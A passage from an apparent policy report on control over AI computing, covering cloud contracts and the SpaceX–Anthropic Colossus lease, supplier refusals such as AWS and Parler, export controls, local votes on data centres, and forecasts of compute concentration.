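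OpenAI's case suggests that even a strict exclusivity term may not last. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, and a note in its public code indicates that it was still moving work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months later. Leaving might have been just as slow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI nevertheless signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI had become valuable enough to renegotiate, but a small developer under the same terms might never be able to.

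The best evidence on priorities in these documents concerns companies outside the partnerships. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed many GPUs for short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. An internal document also included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding. A preference for long commitments was enough to delay a start-up's idea, even if nobody disliked the idea itself.

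The FTC staff studied only three partnerships, received the companies' documents only up to September 2024 and blacked out many passages. Readers often cannot tell which company held a particular right, or whether that company ever used it.

### The Colossus 1 lease

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease Colossus 1 from a competitor, SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models and is part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX and Anthropic both had to describe the lease in filings for their planned share sales. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two descriptions, which differ because the companies amended the deal between the two filings.

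| Document | Price | When either company can leave |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a cheaper start | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

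The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 nearby. If all of them ran all the time, Anthropic was paying about $5.30 an hour for each. Epoch AI thought this price might include a large premium, and noted that the annual bill was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described a three-year agreement, but a week later Musk called it a 180-day lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a much weaker commitment. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had already quoted SpaceX's statement that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. An initial three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was probably giving the shortest time the lease could last, and Bloomberg the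 longest.

Under such a clause, each company can count on only the next three months once the initial periods end. Three months at the full October rate cost about $9.3 billion, or 8 percent of the $120.5 billion maximum.

In posts on X that Willison collected, Musk wrote that he had agreed to the lease after spending time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. He also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Outsiders cannot confirm that SpaceX has this right. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the formal press release contained no such clause, and the exit terms in the two companies' filings, as Cape Fear Advisors quotes them, mention only the initial periods and the 90 days' notice. SpaceX argued to the US securities regulator that it did not have to file the contracts themselves, so a separate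 clause could exist.

Such a clause would matter most before the spring of 2027, because it might let SpaceX end the lease during the initial periods. After that, SpaceX can end it for any reason, including a change in Musk's opinion of Anthropic, and the clause would only let it act faster. Whatever the contract says, Musk presented the lease as a decision based partly on his own judgement of a competitor's safety work, a criterion that a public programme would have had to publish.

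While chips are scarce, ending the lease would hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Anthropic would have more trouble replacing it, according to figures in *Anthropic, Amended*, a second newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). At the full October rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, compared with about $46 billion it expected to spend under longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has arranged another $213.8 billion of capacity, but that capacity either depends on its suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or comes with termination rights. Only about $4.3 billion of it should arrive by the end of September 2027.

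The balance would change if demand for AI fell. Kahn warned that Anthropic's cloud commitments could reduce its margins in that case. The SpaceX lease would be one of the few large commitments Anthropic could drop quickly, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant in a weak market.

### Parler and Amazon

SpaceX and Anthropic have had no public dispute over the lease. The best-documented refusals of service involve ordinary cloud hosting rather than AI chips, but they show how a supplier can use its rights.

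AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, days after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 9 January AWS told the company that Parler had no effective way to keep posts that incited violence off its site, and that AWS would suspend its account just before midnight on 10 January. Parler, which had 15 million accounts, went offline that night.

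Parler sued AWS and asked for an order to restore its service. It relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to correct a breach of contract, but the next clause let AWS suspend or terminate the service immediately if it found the customer in breach. AWS's policy prohibited content that was illegal, abusive or "otherwise objectionable". Parler did not deny that some posts broke this policy, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused the request in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

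AWS and Parler disagreed about how much warning Parler had received. AWS said it had raised the problem repeatedly for weeks. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said AWS had known about Parler's efforts to moderate posts and had seemed keen to expand their business together. Parler also accused AWS of trying to help Twitter, a competitor. Goldman explains in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* that the court found this accusation too speculative, partly because AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed.

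Parler told the court that the suspension threatened it with "extinction". AWS prevailed in the dispute, but Parler survived. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, reported that Parler was using a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website. Its social network returned in mid-February with a small American host, SkySilk, after about five weeks offline following the loss of AWS, the largest cloud provider. Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores at about the time of the AWS suspension, so AWS was not responsible for all the harm to Parler's business.

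Rothstein was deciding only whether to restore the service until a full trial, and she focused mainly on what the contract allowed. She noted that the First Amendment protects free speech from governments, not from private companies such as AWS. A customer with standard terms this broad has little protection unless it can switch providers quickly. An AI developer with a large training run would probably find that harder than Parler did, because thousands of available AI chips are much scarcer than web servers.

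### Microsoft, an Israeli military unit and the International Criminal Court

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

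Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. He said the company had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. According to the Guardian, Microsoft told Israeli officials of its findings late in the week before the announcement. The newspaper also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use AWS.

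Microsoft prevailed in that a military customer lost a service it had wanted to keep. But the customer had several weeks to prepare and apparently could move to another hyperscaler, so the withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. Smith also said Microsoft would continue its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

The case also suggests a limit on what a cloud company knows about its customers. Smith said the review used Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's content. A provider can measure how much storage a customer uses without knowing what is in it. Microsoft acted on information from journalists and their sources. Its employees had also been protesting against its military contracts, which gave managers another reason to investigate.

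The International Criminal Court is a less certain example. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

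Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The statement leaves unclear who disconnected Khan. The Associated Press and Microsoft could both be largely right if Khan lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. Neither the AP's report nor Microsoft's reply establishes how much notice he had.

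If Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan because of the sanctions, the US government got what it wanted without giving Microsoft a separate order. That would be a chokepoint effect of the kind Farrell and Newman describe. Khan found another email service immediately, but the court as a whole took the risk of disconnection seriously, even though by Microsoft's account it had never lost service. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body.

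### Outages

Some customers lose service without any supplier or government intending it. On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and many other services, including Amazon's own Alexa. AWS later explained that two automated programs had interfered with each other while updating the list of internet addresses for its DynamoDB database service. This left the list empty, so other software could not find the database. Engineers restored the list in under three hours, but the backlog and related faults took about twelve more hours to clear.

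The same data centres in Northern Virginia had failed badly before. In February 2017 an AWS engineer mistyped a command and removed far more storage servers than intended, and in December 2021 an automatic adjustment overloaded AWS's internal network. Many customers stayed in Northern Virginia after both outages. Running a duplicate system elsewhere costs money every month, while a large outage happens every few years, so staying may be a sensible choice rather than a sign that customers are trapped. Other organisations did not know they depended on Northern Virginia, because they had bought a service from a company that used AWS.

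Outages are a fairer measure of dependence than disputes, because they affect every customer in a region, including those who would never have a dispute with AWS. They also show that dependence is different from power. AWS gained no concessions from its customers during the October 2025 outage, and some of its own products stopped working. But a company that cannot function for a day without AWS has good reason to take a threat from AWS seriously.

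The effect on AI work would depend on the job. A developer can usually restart a training run from a recent saved copy and lose only hours of work. A hospital or bank that relies on a model for its daily work must wait for the provider to recover unless it has arranged a backup.

### Governments and chips

Under the American export controls of October 2022, the Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made with American technology in foreign factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan. They can affect a whole country's supply, not just a single site as a local government's building permit does.

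The US government kept the power to decide which chips Nvidia could sell in China. Nvidia lost each formal decision but kept adapting, and it regained part of the market. It designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 export limits, and the government restricted that chip too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, for which the government began to require a licence in April 2025. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share.

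Neither of them fully controlled where the chips went. By the highest estimate given earlier, smugglers brought four times as much Nvidia compute into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 as the country had bought legally since 2022. The Chinese government also discouraged its companies from buying the H20 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. Two governments with opposite aims can therefore limit a company's choice of chips.

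### Governments and models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

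The government prevailed over Anthropic for those 19 days. Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. It is harder to say whether the government also won lasting concessions, because it has published so little. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Taking a model off the market is different from taking away chips. Anthropic could still use its rented computing for research, training and its other models, and it could put the two models back as soon as the government allowed. Chinese developers under chip controls may release any model they can train, subject to their own government's rules, but they have less computing to train it with. Chip controls take longer to have an effect because a country keeps the chips it already owns. Their effects also take longer to undo, because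 developers will have missed experiments they lacked the computing to run.

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic runs its models on computers that it and its cloud partners control. If a developer has released an open-weight model, thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot recall, even when ordered to. Concentrated computing therefore strengthens a government's power over models, because the government has only a few companies to instruct. The same order would have required much more enforcement if a thousand independent hosts had been running the models.

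On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. China could therefore sell access to a model while keeping the model itself at home. The draft sensibly exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, since it can't be recalled.

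It is too early to say whether companies will change the Chinese draft before it becomes final, but they already have to comply with part of it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, expect power to move from the American government to technology companies. They describe a loop in which agencies outsource a task, come to depend on the company that performs it, and so give that company influence over the next round of outsourcing. They contrast technology companies with the United Fruit Company and the large oil companies of the twentieth century. Those earlier companies had enormous political influence, but the government did not need them to run its own offices.

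The June order is evidence against a strong version of this argument, because the government acted against Anthropic, a leading AI company, and Anthropic obeyed. But Anthropic mostly rents its compute. An order that seriously harmed Amazon or Microsoft would be a better test, since federal agencies store their records and run their software on those companies' clouds. If the government and the owners of compute are allies, as Tan and Thelen argue, the government may seldom want to give such an order. A lack of open conflict could therefore mean that the companies have leverage, that the government does, or that they agree.

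### Compliance before any dispute

Most customers who give way to a supplier or a government probably do so before anyone hears of it. Suppose that N customers in a year want to do something their supplier would object to, and that a share a of them drop the idea beforehand. If the rest go ahead and the supplier acts against them all, then:

open disputes = N × (1 − a)

Two open disputes a year could mean that 200 customers considered a plan their supplier opposed and 99 percent dropped it, or that only two considered one and neither gave way. The supplier is far more powerful in the first case, but the public record is the same in both. Disputes can even become rarer as a supplier's power grows. If the share of 200 such customers who give way rises from 90 to 99 percent, open disputes fall from 20 to 2.

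The customers who do end up in a dispute are also unusual, so averages from their cases would not describe ordinary customers. Parler advertised its light moderation, and it might have lost the users who came for that reason if it had obeyed AWS in advance. A company to which the disputed content mattered little would have deleted it. Unit 8200's use of Azure became public because journalists investigated it, and they are more likely to investigate an intelligence agency than a firm that makes accounting software.

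OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is a rare public example of a company complying with a government request rather than an order. The public learned of it because many people were waiting for the model. If a developer agreed to a government official's request to drop an unannounced project, there would be no delayed launch to notice.

Suppliers hold some of the missing information. A regulator with the FTC's power to demand documents could ask each cloud company for every warning it sent under its acceptable-use policy in a given year, and how the customer responded. If AWS warned a thousand customers and suspended ten, and most of the others changed their behaviour, the number of suspensions would greatly understate its influence. The regulator would need to separate the warnings by subject, because some would have gone to fraudsters or spammers, whose compliance is not a concern. It would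 also have to question customers directly, because those who gave up an idea after reading the policy would never have received a warning.

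## Local votes, permits and opinion on data centres

Companies that want to build data centres need permission from public bodies, whose votes are recorded, whereas customers usually make concessions to cloud companies in private. These votes have stopped some projects and moved others, which makes them the clearest power that ordinary citizens have over AI infrastructure. But they are about land, taxes and electricity, and have much less to do with how the chips inside will be used.

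### From farmland to a power supply

Harwood, North Dakota, is a town of fewer than a thousand people about ten miles from Fargo. In 2025 Applied Digital, a Texas-based developer, chose it for Polaris Forge 2, a two-building, 280-megawatt data centre. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, names Oracle as the end user. Oracle rents computing to other companies, so two or three contracts may separate the people whose programs run in Harwood from the town council.

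Applied Digital needed only willing sellers to get the land. In July 2025 the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with the company. The public heard about the project in August, and the city council approved it the next month, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, a software developer who became a leading local opponent, says residents had about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law requires. Both accounts may be true, because meetings held after the company has picked its site leave little to discuss except details. The confidentiality agreements come close to a nondecision by Bachrach and Baratz's stricter definition, because some residents wanted to object and lost most of the time in which an objection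 could have helped.

*North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that in September the council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use.

State legislatures decide whether to exempt computing equipment from sales tax, and local bodies can reduce property tax, as three of them did for Amazon at New Carlisle. Legislators introduced more than 300 data centre bills in 41 states in 2026, almost twice as many as the year before, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026). In North Carolina, a bill to repeal a data centre subsidy became a bill to repeal a tax exemption for solar energy.

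Decisions about electricity involve another set of people. Harwood's local supplier, Cass County Electric Cooperative, belongs to its customers, who elect the board that sets its rates. A new load of 280 megawatts also needs capacity on high-voltage lines, so the owners of those lines and the regional grid operator must agree to the connection. Most Americans instead buy their electricity from an investor-owned utility, whose rates a state commission approves.

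A local vote against a data centre does not always stop it. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and obtained a settlement that let them build, according to Schneier and Sanders's July 2026 essay *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*. The township had no vote on the site's power contracts, which Michigan's utility regulator approved in December 2025 without the full hearing that the state's attorney general had wanted. The utility had blacked out parts of the published contracts.

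States can also give towns control over where data centres are built, or take it away. South Dakota passed a law that lets local governments regulate or ban data centres, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania* explains that Pennsylvania requires every municipality to zone for all legal uses of land. A town there can therefore influence where a data centre goes but can hardly exclude data centres altogether. One Pennsylvania bill would create a statewide board to approve large energy projects. *Pennsylvania's Power* (Sum and Woluchem, 2026), a brief from the non-profit Data & Society, counted more than 30 data centre bills in the state, including proposals to standardise local zoning rules.

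Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres. The governor of Texas imposed one in August 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). Texas is one of the three states with the most planned data centres, so its moratorium probably affects more computing than any town's ban.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, but the breakdown in Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) includes 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres.

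| What the measures would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres fully or partly | 17 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| State opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Allow particular sites or support terms for a project | 6 | Rejected |
| State support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
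| Require reviews of large projects (Harwood) | 1 | Rejected |

Other counts differ slightly. Rogelberg cites a consultancy that found 45 measures. Hatfield (2026), in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, says at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centres. The count of places is lower than the count of measures partly because Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four separate pieces of land.

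Winning 40 of 41 contests is a very strong result, but the places that voted were not typical. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. A measure usually gets onto a ballot because residents collect signatures or a council wants an answer from voters, and neither is likely where nobody has proposed a data centre. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

Harwood, the one exception, voted on approval rules for large industrial projects rather than on data centres themselves. The measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve such a project, but would not have affected Polaris Forge 2. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. Mayor Blake Hankey had argued that it covered other businesses too and would cost too much for a small city, and the regional chamber of commerce helped to pay for mailers against it. Swartz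 complained that the ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was. Minot Daily News also quotes the head of the state's League of Cities, who considers the vote a good example of local government at work.

Harwood's residents voted more than a year after the council had approved the project. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, also voted after a project had been approved, in their case a $15 billion campus that the developer Vantage planned for OpenAI and Oracle. In April 2026 they voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). The measure requires voters to approve tax incentives. In both places, residents organised in response to one data centre and then voted on rules for future ones.

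### What the polls asked

Opposition to local data centres was already high before the autumn campaigns. From 2 to 18 March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, and 27 percent were in favour (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

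Other questions gave lower figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found 49 percent opposed to new data centres nearby in a survey that also ended in March, and 61 percent in one from 16 June to 19 July. Opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 percent of Americans in January to half in October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). The wording affects the level of opposition, so the rise within each series is better evidence than any single percentage.

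The Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January and 10,548 from 20 July to 9 August, asking whether data centres are "mostly good or bad" for five things. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) gives the results as shares of all adults, but in January Pew put this question only to the three-quarters who had heard of data centres (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 185*, 2026). By August, 88 percent had heard of them. If Pew used the same filter then, dividing the August shares by 0.88 gives shares of the people who were asked, which allows a fairer comparison.

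| "Mostly bad" for | All adults, January | All adults, August | Had heard of them, January | Had heard of them, August (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 40% | 56% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 20% | 27% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 16% | 24% |

About half of the apparent rise in concern about the environment therefore came from more people having heard of data centres. Concern about life near a data centre rose sharply even among people who already knew of them. In the summer survey, six in ten adults said a new data centre in their area would make them uncomfortable, including 54 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats.

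Whether people object to the building or to the AI matters for the question of control. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and relatively few mentioned AI. In May, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* gave 1,000 people a list of considerations. The most common choice was higher energy or water prices, at 58.8 percent, but 43.7 percent chose job losses from AI or automation, and 36.5 percent chose AI changing society for the worse. Resources come to mind first, but people also seem to worry about AI when reminded of it.

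*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakens if AI companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. A company could keep both promises without giving anyone else influence over its models.

### Competition for electricity

A data centre can affect people who live too far away to hear it by reserving electricity capacity that new homes need. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housing developers that large new electricity connections in parts of the west London boroughs of Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow might have to wait until as late as 2035. Data centre operators had reserved much of the remaining capacity because the area lies along major fibre-optic routes. If a data centre reserves 50 megawatts and a home needs 2 kilowatts at peak times, the reservation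 takes up enough capacity for 25,000 homes, even before the data centre uses it.

Data centres got ahead of housing in the queue for electricity connections in west London mostly because the companies behind them applied first, and no council voted for that order. Network companies later found ways to connect many smaller housing schemes sooner, so some housing developers faced shorter delays than they had been warned about. The warning came before ChatGPT was released, so ordinary cloud services, more than AI, had filled the queue.

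Ireland has gone further in making data centre growth a public decision. Its Central Statistics Office found that data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, more than all urban homes. By then, the grid operator had largely stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin. In December 2025, the energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand.

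The clearest sign of a power shortage in the United States comes from PJM, which runs the grid for much of the area between Illinois and the Atlantic coast. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and its auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). The shortfall is about three times the power planned for the New Carlisle campus. A shortage raises prices for everyone on the grid, including residents of towns that turned data centres away.

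### Private power plants

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid increasingly build their own power supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, some of which developers will probably never build. It also estimates that about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's contracted sites will come from on-site gas plants.

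Such plants change who makes decisions about a data centre's power supply. Usually, a developer applies to a utility, which studies whether its lines and power stations can meet the demand and plans any upgrades. A state commission then decides how much of the cost the developer pays and how much falls on other customers. These utilities are monopolies that have historically controlled both the power supply and access to the grid, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. A developer with its own turbines can bypass the utility's timetable and, if it stays off the grid entirely, the commission's ruling on costs. It still needs gas, local permission for the buildings and an air pollution permit.

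SpaceXAI, then called xAI, ran gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis before it had a permit for them. The county health department permitted fifteen in July 2025. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where different officials handled permits. This gave it a choice of regulator that a utility's customers don't have.

Private power plants may still save other electricity customers money, because those customers do not have to pay for new lines and power stations. But the plants use gas and turbines that utilities also want, and a data centre off the grid contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs. Ireland's rule suggests that private supply need not end public control. A regulator there required developers to bring their own supply, so it kept the power to set the terms.

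### Whether a veto over buildings reaches the companies

Schneier and Sanders accept most of the complaints about data centres but think the focus on them helps AI companies. They see the companies' concentrated wealth and political influence as the larger danger. Companies can absorb the loss of many proposals, and local campaigns do best against speculative plans that might have failed anyway. Well-funded projects such as the one in Saline Township tend to go ahead. Land disputes also take up attention that could go to AI's effects on medicine, law or teaching. Schneier and Sanders would rather have states regulate AI, tax its computation, limit corporate money in politics and support publicly controlled AI.

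Data & Society gives siting much more weight. The brief by Sum and Woluchem calls local authority "one of the few meaningful tools communities have" against large projects, according to Inside Climate News' *As Tech Groups Predict Huge Pennsylvania Data-Center Growth*. Data & Society's *The Hidden Costs of AI* describes local government as a necessary check on who bears the costs and who benefits. On this view, a town that gives up its veto would get nothing comparable in return, because its residents have no vote in decisions at OpenAI or Oracle.

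The arithmetic of siting favours Schneier and Sanders as long as towns decide separately. If a developer can apply to n towns and each refuses with probability r, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − rⁿ

Even if each town independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, a developer that tries ten towns has an 89 percent chance of finding a site. The refusals delay the developer and may leave it with a worse location. But towns copy one another, and a governor can refuse for hundreds of them at once, so the developer's chance of success can be much lower. Companies can also look for sites that towns don't control. Schneier and Sanders mention federal land, and Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, argue that even the possibility of data centres in space shows the weakness of resistance that depends on living near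 the harm.

The claim that data centres distract people from AI companies has less support. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. That share should have fallen if data centres were drawing concern away from AI itself. It did not rise either, so the local campaigns had apparently not won many new supporters for regulation. The surveys cannot show whether legislators spent time on data centres that they would otherwise have spent on AI companies.

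Neither position has much evidence that a local vote changes what the computers are used for. None of the November measures, as Ballotpedia describes them, depends on the work the computers would do. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Those limits apply whether a cluster is for cancer research or for targeting advertisements. When a town refuses a project, the developer can put the same chips elsewhere and run the same jobs.

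A council could in principle negotiate a voluntary contract over how a data centre is used, for instance by offering a tax exemption in return for computing time for a local university. A zoning rule about which models a tenant may run would be much harder to defend in court, because zoning concerns land. The council would also need to bargain with the company that would use the chips, and in Harwood a different company, the developer, wanted the permit.

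Local votes could have a larger effect by limiting the total supply of computing. If enough places refuse new data centres, capacity will grow more slowly and chips will cost more to rent, which would probably hurt university groups and start-ups before it hurt developers with ten-year contracts. Most bans also apply only to new data centres, so a successful campaign could slow the growth of AI while strengthening the companies that already own data centres.

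## Forecasts of control over AI computing and its long-term effects

Several things besides local bans could change who controls AI computing over the next few years. The largest developers are growing faster than the industry as a whole, governments are competing to host data centres, and a fall in investment could bankrupt some owners. Several writers look further ahead and argue that when AI does most of the work people do now, whoever controls it could rule or do business with little need for anyone else's cooperation. The near-term forecasts extend recent trends, so new data can soon correct them. The long-term forecasts rely mainly on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives.

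### Two developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI uses a deliberately naive calculation to show where the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic could lead. Suppose the two together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly their share at the end of 2025, and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. After t years:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

Their share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84 percent after five. Soon after, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the trend has to break within six years. The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two growth rates because that difference compounds.

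| Two developers' yearly growth, if the world's total triples | Time to double their share | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (10 percent faster than the world) | 7.3 years | 32% |
| 3.6 times (20 percent faster) | 3.8 years | 50% |
| 4 times (33 percent faster) | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 4.5 times (50 percent faster) | 1.7 years | Would pass 100% within four years |

Nobody knows the difference precisely enough to choose among these rows. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year through 2025, but its plans point to slower growth. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its power capacity will grow about 2.5 times a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts the world's current growth in power capacity at about 2.2 times a year. OpenAI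 would then be growing only 14 percent faster than the world, and at that rate a 20 percent share takes more than five years to double. Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI, so the two companies' combined share could still rise much faster.

A lack of funding may stop the trend before it reaches its mathematical limit. Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. As long as the two developers have a small share of the industry's computing, they can grow by taking more of what the industry already builds. Once they use most of it, they can quadruple their computing only if the whole industry quadruples its own. Epoch AI estimates that this would require spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper.

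If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 percent of today's world output. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026) that American railway construction peaked at nearly 5 percent of GDP in the early 1870s, and a crash followed. Epoch AI thinks AI spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly sped up the economy. If spending levelled off, developers would still add chips every year, but more slowly.

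The two developers could use a large share of the world's compute without owning it. If each used 42 percent, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for use would be above 3,500, three times the present figure for ownership, even if today's hyperscalers still owned most of the chips. The hyperscalers would have two very large customers that they could hardly replace, and those customers would have no other suppliers to turn to.

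### Regional shares to 2031

Europe 2031 also forecasts that the capacity of the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The United States would have a little under 70 percent of that capacity, China about 15, Europe just over 5, and the rest of the world about 11.

The European figure has the most evidence behind it. The forecasters added up the planned capacity of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, which comes to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. They assume developers will build most of what they have announced. For China, they rely partly on unpublished work by another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The American share is what remains, so any error in the other regions' figures changes it too.

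Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of AI computing, because its chips do less computation per watt. The forecasters put China's present share at 11.5 percent by power but only about 5 percent in H100e, though other estimates based on customs records put it at about 10 percent. If the forecasters' conversion still held in 2031, a 15 percent share by power would equal only about 7 percent in H100e.

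They also describe a future in which a much more ambitious policy raises Europe's share to 15 percent. The world total would stay about the same, because chip factories are already producing close to their limit, and most of Europe's gain would come out of the American share. European governments would have more sites to permit, tax or inspect. But the plan includes attracting American AI companies, so many of the people who allocate the chips might still work in California.

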